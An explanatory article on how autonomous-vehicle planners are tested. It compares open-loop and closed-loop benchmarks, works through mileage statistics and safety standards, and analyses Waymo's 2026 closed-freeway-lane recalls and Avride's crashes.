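A closed-loop test lets the car follow its own plan. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a large dataset of recorded driving, defines two versions. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles replay their recorded paths even if the car is now in the way, while in the reactive version they respond to it.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports results from both kinds of test for planners on nuPlan, with all scores out of 100.

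| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, learned, sees only the route's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM, a decades-old rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 92 |

The planners that matched human driving most closely in open-loop tests drove worst in closed-loop simulation. In one scene, IDM safely chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open chose the human's lane but drifted off the road as its errors compounded. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. An engineer who tuned the planner by its open-loop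 score would have kept a change that made it drive worse.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the simulated traffic follows a rule much like IDM, which may raise IDM's score. This can't explain most of IDM's lead over Urban Driver, because IDM still scored 76 to Urban Driver's 53 when the traffic replayed recordings. It may matter for the comparison with PlanCNN, which scored 73 with replayed traffic.

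Better open-loop scores do carry some information. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort)/12

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared planners' published scores with their closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator. Distance from the human's path did not reliably predict the closed-loop ranking of seven planners. The NAVSIM score, which is zero for any plan that leaves the road, however closely it follows the human's, did much better across eight planners, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With so few planners, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The NAVSIM ranking was least reliable among the top planners, where three with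 scores between 91.6 and 93.5 got 67, 89 and 83 in closed loop.

A planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), a planner received stored information from earlier drives at the same place instead of current camera images. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras and 72.9 with neither. The stored information included the road layout, and the planner drove more slowly where traffic was usually heavy. If the human driver was already braking when the four seconds began, the planner could keep braking. The same approach worked far less well on Bench2Drive.

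*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 ordinary right-angle turns from three simulators built from real recordings. On NAVSIM, four well-known planners produced good plans for 86% to 95% of turns. In closed-loop tests, those four and two others passed 36% of turns on average, and none scored above 68% on any simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

Gao and colleagues then nudged cars as they entered junctions. Moving a car 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference, but rotating it by 4 degrees towards its weaker side made three planners fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. NAVSIM could not reveal this because its scenes start at or near positions a human driver reached. Training with DAgger helped raise one lane-keeping model's score from 19% to 76% in the simulator used for training.

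### What the newest closed-loop scores mean

Planners now score close to the maximum on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interaction. *MOVER* (2026) reports a driving score of 96.6 out of 100, with 90% of routes completed successfully. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 97.7 by adding hand-built driving skills and checks to AutoMoT, a learned planner. An expert program that receives the exact position of everything in the simulator scores 97.0.

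Planners usually train on the same kinds of scene that the Bench2Drive benchmark tests. To test them on less familiar scenes, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA scene, and the other changes one thing, such as the shape of an obstacle. Across seven learned planners, the success rate on the changed routes fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. A rule-based program with perfect information still succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were drivable.

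Some of the failures seem to come from missing concepts. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left its large warning sign, one planner's score fell from 100 to 0, even though it received the exact positions of objects. It had apparently learned to avoid cones. Four planners, including one with lidar, drove into a wall that blocked the road and usually had a picture of a road on it. They coped much better when animals replaced pedestrians or stickers partly covered stop signs.

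Newer systems do better on Fail2Drive, but some of the gain can come from adapting them to the benchmark. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 64% of routes. With the additions from ROSE-Drive, it reached 82% before they were adapted to Fail2Drive and 89% afterwards. The 82% is the better estimate of how the system would handle other unexpected situations. On Longest6, which Huang and colleagues did not use during development, the final system scored only 52, up from 25. That score is low partly because the routes are longer, which leaves room for more infractions.

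*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes another rare-event benchmark, NavSafe-∞, which contains 280 scenarios drawn from real driving, in 28 categories. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases on this benchmark, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. These benchmarks mostly test openly released models, so they give little evidence about Waymo's or Tesla's private software.

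Closed-loop scores can reward the wrong behaviour. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a test that narrows a gap between obstacles step by step until no car can fit. In one matched pair of runs with the gap fully closed, a planner that stopped scored 39.1, while one that pushed past the blockage and hit it scored 54.5. *Safe2Drive* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive's driving score does not directly account for whether a car tried to brake before a collision, so a developer who chooses software by that score may overlook this difference.

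### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Instead of choosing scenarios, a company could simply drive until the record speaks for itself. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/n

Roughly 1.1 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that showing that self-driving cars match this rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

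Even that would only show that the car is probably no worse than average. To measure the car's death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count of N is about 1.96/√N. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Police record about one crash per 530,000 miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough for the same kind of comparison. But a car that rarely has minor crashes may still fail in a way that kills people, such as by not recognising a truck across a highway.

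The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death and then installs an update with a fault that kills someone every 50 million miles on average. The old record contains no information about the new fault. If the company tests the update for 10 million miles, there is an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) that the fault causes no deaths during the test.

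Most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, so it would be wasteful to discard all the miles driven on earlier software. To keep counting those miles, engineers need evidence that the update doesn't affect how the car handles the situations it previously drove through safely. This is hard to establish for a neural network whose parts are all trained together, and it can be hard for modular software too. Waymo's August 2025 release changed its cars' predictions, which affected how they responded to school buses.

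### Hazards with nothing broken

An older car-industry standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctioning electronics, such as a brake controller that loses power. It would not have caught the fault in Tempe, where the software followed a bad design. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, from 2019, as addressing hazards from inadequate performance, poor awareness of the situation and foreseeable misuse. The full standard followed in 2022.

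ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A pedestrian on a marked crosswalk in daylight is a known scenario and should be safe. A pedestrian in front of a low sun is known and hazardous if engineers have found that the camera misses people in that light. They can add a sensor, change the software or keep the car off the road at that hour. A pickup towed backwards at an angle was presumably a hazard unknown to Waymo until December 2023. Many other unusual scenes are unknown but harmless.

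The developer must shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the unknown group, this means searching for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. An analyst can start from a weakness. For example, if the software forgets an object's history whenever its label changes, the analyst looks for objects whose label might keep changing, such as a person pushing a bicycle. The analyst can also start from what the car might meet on the road, such as rain, glare, roadworks and unusual loads, and ask how each would affect every part of the system.

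Learned software makes testing harder because no document states exactly what a network should recognise. Mohseni and colleagues cite an assessment that found about 40% of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to machine learning.

Under UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe where it will drive. A claim that the car yields to pedestrians away from crosswalks might rest on the training data, simulation results, track tests and a review of near misses. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider, and it calls for independent assessment and for measurements after release that could prove the argument wrong. It sets no required mileage or pass mark. A developer can therefore write an orderly safety case around an assumption that nobody has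 questioned, so the assessor's independence matters.

Legal rules differ in how much of this they demand:

- **United States:** Federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public service.
- **European Union:** Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires authorities to examine the manufacturer's safety analysis, audit its safety management and check performance in tests. Article 39 of the general approval law, which Tesla's dossier invokes, requires test results showing that a new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules demand.
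- **United Nations:** In January 2026 a working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving that asks for a safety case, an audit and monitoring in service.

### Finding a missing dimension

Suppose a tester simulates a car driving at 12 m/s beside a pavement where someone is walking. The tester then changes one thing at a time and records the car's speed when it is 12 metres from the person.

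| Change | Speed | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| None: an adult walks along a clear pavement by day | 12 m/s | Yes |
| Object: a child instead of an adult | 9 m/s | Yes |
| Motion: the adult runs towards the kerb | 7 m/s | Yes |
| Lighting: night | 10 m/s | Yes |
| Road state: scaffolding blocks the pavement | 12 m/s | No |

In the last run, the adult steps into the road to get round the scaffolding. With a half-second delay and firm braking, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it hits the adult at 7.7 m/s. If it had slowed to 8 m/s beforehand, it could have stopped in less than 9 metres.

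In one test, scaffolding blocks the pavement and the car passes without slowing down. A careful driver would slow down because a pedestrian might step into the road to get around it. The detector may have missed the scaffolding, so the tester moves it into the car's lane. The car stops, which shows that it can detect scaffolding, but its software does not consider whether the pavement is passable when predicting where pedestrians will walk.

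Testing combinations of conditions could have hidden the car's failure to respond to the scaffolding. With a child present at night, the car might slow enough to stop in time anyway, and the tester would record a pass. Testers therefore need to check whether the car responded to the right thing as well as whether it avoided a crash.

Testing conditions one at a time can miss faults that appear only when two coincide. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations. A tester can cover every pair of values in about 15 runs, but those runs may miss a fault that occurs only under three particular conditions at once.

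### Can anyone test for what they haven't imagined?

The tester found the fault because blocked pavements were already on the list. Without that entry, every run would have passed. Gerstenecker and colleagues concede that testing can never fully resolve the problem of rare scenarios, and no standard can make people list scenarios they have not thought of. Developers can partly address this problem in three ways.

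Developers can generate test scenarios automatically. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes a method that turns ordinary driving recordings into collision scenarios and provides examples of how to avoid the crash. A search program can try thousands of variations, concentrating on those that come closest to a collision, and often finds combinations that no person would have tried. It can't find failures involving scaffolding if the simulator doesn't include any, and it may find crashes that only happen because the simulated traffic behaves oddly. Schofield and colleagues found that when the simulator did not control the test car, the vehicles that affect that car lost the most realism.

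In shadow mode, the software runs in a car that a person is driving and plans without controlling anything. Engineers review the moments when its plan differs sharply from what the driver did. If drivers keep slowing beside scaffolding and the software never does, the disagreement will show up even if nobody thought of scaffolding. This is probably the best way to discover a missing dimension before release. But it is an open-loop test, so it can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control. Many disagreements will also be harmless differences in driving style.

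A staged release starts with a few cars, easy streets and a supervisor on board, then expands as the cars' driving record grows. It exposes the cars to real surprises while limiting how many people a fault can hurt, but it can miss rare failures. If a small fleet drives 1 million miles without a particular kind of failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, by the 3/n rule. Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so that rate would mean six failures a week.

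## Checking whether a repair worked

Some faults only appear once the cars are in service. The company then has to repair the software and check whether the repair worked. In 2026, Waymo tried three times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and after each attempt, cars drove into closed lanes again.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The first six incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended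 in July.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police chased a car carrying a San Francisco couple as it sped through a construction zone that same month.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. It told NHTSA that the cars might enter a construction zone by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", by failing to recognise the zone, or both. Repairing the first fault means changing the car's priorities, while repairing the second means improving its perception. Waymo left the form's cause field blank and didn't say how many of the 13 incidents involved each fault.

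From 16 June, Waymo installed software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also let remote assistance staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole affected fleet had the new software by 29 June.

Rivers reported that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the company's next recall filing, which Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction. These appear to be the three cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

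The following day, by Rivers' account, another Waymo car tried to pass police on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The police were running a rolling roadblock, in which, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often to let crews clear debris or a crash ahead.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the department noted the Highway 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other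 markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had allowed it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs the traffic. Reports differ on how many cars they cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online register of incidents, mentions a report that gives 3,871. That figure is from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving. The November recalls also include the sixth generation, and Rivers's total of 4,488 is almost certainly right.

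Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has one.

### What counts as the same failure

Before counting incidents, a company has to define what counts as one. If Waymo had checked its April measures only by looking for cars that drove past ramp signs, it would have missed the seven that drove between cones in May. A check limited to construction zones would have missed the rolling roadblock, where police closed the road without cones. A better definition of an incident would be a car driving, or trying to drive, where someone with authority has closed the road.

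That definition also covers an officer holding back traffic at a junction. The recall for hand-directed traffic followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Perhaps the software dropped the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. If so, it needs to keep the instruction until someone releases the car, just as Uber's software needed to keep its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement when it reclassified her.

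Hogan suggests that a test should also include someone who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light, and an officer sending it towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use. On 6 November, Waymo finished installing its update for hand-directed traffic, but as with the school-bus recall, this only means that the cars have the new software.

A wide definition puts minor and serious events in the same count. A car that stops just past the first cone is much less dangerous than one that drives among workers at 60 mph. The company can tell such events apart by recording the speed, the type of closure and whether anyone was nearby.

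### Counting opportunities as well as incidents

The number of incidents depends on how often the cars encounter closed lanes:

incidents = closed lanes encountered × chance of entering each one

Keeping the cars off freeways reduces the number of encounters to zero, so a month without incidents gives no information about whether the software has improved. The 6 November update also seems intended to reduce the number of encounters. That is a sensible precaution, but a car that still encounters a closed lane may be just as likely to enter it as before.

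Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 closed lanes in May and enters 6 of them. In October it encounters 4,000 and enters 12. The number of incidents has doubled, but the share of closed lanes entered has halved, from 0.6% to 0.3%. Measuring incidents per mile instead would be misleading, because a car can't make this mistake on an open freeway.

Waymo's June filing doesn't include the number of closed lanes its cars passed safely. Without that number, the dates of the incidents can support very different conclusions about the June repair.

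| Before the repair | After the repair | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 in 38 days (11 April to 18 May) | 11 in 40 days (1 October to 9 November) | Down by a fifth |
| 13 in about six months (from the start of public freeway rides) | 11 in 40 days (1 October to 9 November) | About four times as many |
| 13 in about six months (from the start of public freeway rides) | 11 in 138 days (25 June to 9 November) | Roughly the same |

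The comparison in the top row makes the repair look more effective than it should, because the earlier period starts and ends on days with incidents. The bottom row assumes that no incidents occurred between 25 June and 30 September, which the published counts don't establish. The count of 13 may also be incomplete, since Waymo's filing mentions "other events" without describing them. None of the rows adjusts for the growth of the fleet or for the weeks in spring when Waymo restricted freeway driving.

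A company can avoid this problem by deciding, before it installs the repair, which periods to compare, what counts as an incident and what result would count as success. Otherwise both the company and its critics will be tempted to choose the comparison that best supports their side.

### How long a quiet period needs to last

Suppose a fleet would have three incidents a month on average if nothing changed, and each happens independently of the others. The chance of a month with none is

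e⁻³ ≈ 5%

Even if the repair did nothing, about one month in twenty would have no incidents. If the fleet averaged only one incident a month, the chance of a month without incidents would be 37%, so such a month would be very weak evidence that the repair worked.

Waymo's incidents were not independent. The 13 in April and May happened on just three days. If a fleet still averages three incidents a month, but they always come in groups of three, there is an average of one group a month. The chance of a month with no incidents is then e⁻¹, or 37%, and it takes about three months for the chance of seeing no incidents to fall to 5%.

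Waymo had three bad days in about six months, or about one every two months. At that rate, it could have expected about 1.6 bad days between 25 June and the end of September without any repair, and the chance of having none was about 20%. Even if those months were free of incidents, that would be weak evidence that the June software worked.

One reason for such groups is that every car in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose 100 cars pass each of 1,000 lane closures. If they have human drivers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the cones, about 100 cars will enter closed lanes, spread over about 95 closures and nearly always one per closure. Now suppose all the cars have identical software that misreads one layout in 1,000. About 100 cars will still enter, but all at the same closure, where the workers will face one car after another. Real cars approach from different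 positions and in different traffic, so they won't all make the mistake, but many could.

A fleet also has an advantage over human drivers, because its operator can close a stretch of road to every car as soon as the first one makes a mistake. Waymo's filing doesn't give the times or exact locations of the seven entries on 18 May, so we can't tell whether a faster warning would have prevented the later ones.

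### What the repair might break

Since June, Waymo's software has slowed the car when it detects a possible construction zone. Suppose the software wrongly detects a zone once every 1,000 freeway miles, and the fleet drives 200,000 freeway miles a week. The fleet would then slow down needlessly 200 times a week. Each slowdown risks a rear-end collision, so engineers need to count those collisions and hard braking by the drivers behind, as well as entries into closed lanes.

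Changing the priorities could make the car stay out of a closed lane even when entering it would be safest. The software presumably gave so much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards because some of them, such as a car stopped in a live lane, are deadly. Steering into a closed but empty lane might occasionally be the safest way to avoid one. Tests of the repair should therefore include closed lanes with and without such a hazard nearby, to check that the car chooses correctly in both cases.

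Engineers can also replay recordings of the original incidents with the old and new software, so that both versions are tested on the same road layout. But the new software should do well on those recordings, since its developers knew about them. For a harder test, engineers could hide some incidents from the people writing the repair and change the others by spacing the cones more widely or removing a sign.

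### Testing with a person on board

Paoletto reported that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This lets the company collect encounters with closed lanes while someone is there to take over. If its cars passed 3,000 closed lanes without entering any, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the chance of entering one is below 1 in 1,000. The company would have to count a takeover just before the cones as a failure, unless a simulation showed that the car would have stayed out by itself.

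A person in the driver's seat doesn't prevent every crash. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash, according to The Machine Record. One crash caused a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA said this behavior may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", Reuters reported.

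The monitors may have prevented other crashes, so there would probably have been more than 16 without them. Avride said its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. This rate is better evidence than a raw count, but it could also fall because the cars drove more of their miles on easier roads.

In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride was due to update all of them by the end of that month. The Machine Record's summary of the recall covers the lane-change crashes but not the failure to slow for a stopped vehicle. If Avride counts only lane-change crashes after the update, it could report a success while the cars keep hitting things in their own lane.

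### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo often answers criticism of a particular fault by pointing to its overall safety record. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that the company's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Rivers gives a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

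In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

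These differences are large and would be hard to explain away. But the company's researchers chose the human benchmark, which depends on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. The study also covers only surface streets and predates Waymo's public freeway service, so it provides no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

The most serious crashes are also so rare that the size of the reduction is uncertain. Suppose a claim of 95% fewer crashes is based on 2 crashes where human drivers would have had 40. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to more than 99% because of chance alone. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a useful comparison of deaths.

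A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be much worse in one situation. Set the human injury rate at 1 everywhere. Suppose a fleet's rate is 0.2 in ordinary driving but 10 near closed lanes, which account for 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21

The fleet has 79% fewer injuries overall, even though it is ten times as dangerous near closed lanes. Fixing that fault completely would lower the overall rate only from 0.21 to about 0.20, so engineers couldn't use the average to check the repair. Passengers and most pedestrians benefit from the low average, while road workers face the extra danger.

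The lack of collisions in the autumn incidents is only weakly reassuring. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries. The true risk is probably much lower, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding things they detect, but 11 incidents are too few to show it.

The DMV's restriction fits this mixed evidence. It bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, where the repeated failures happened, but lets them keep carrying passengers on surface streets, where the injury record is strongest.
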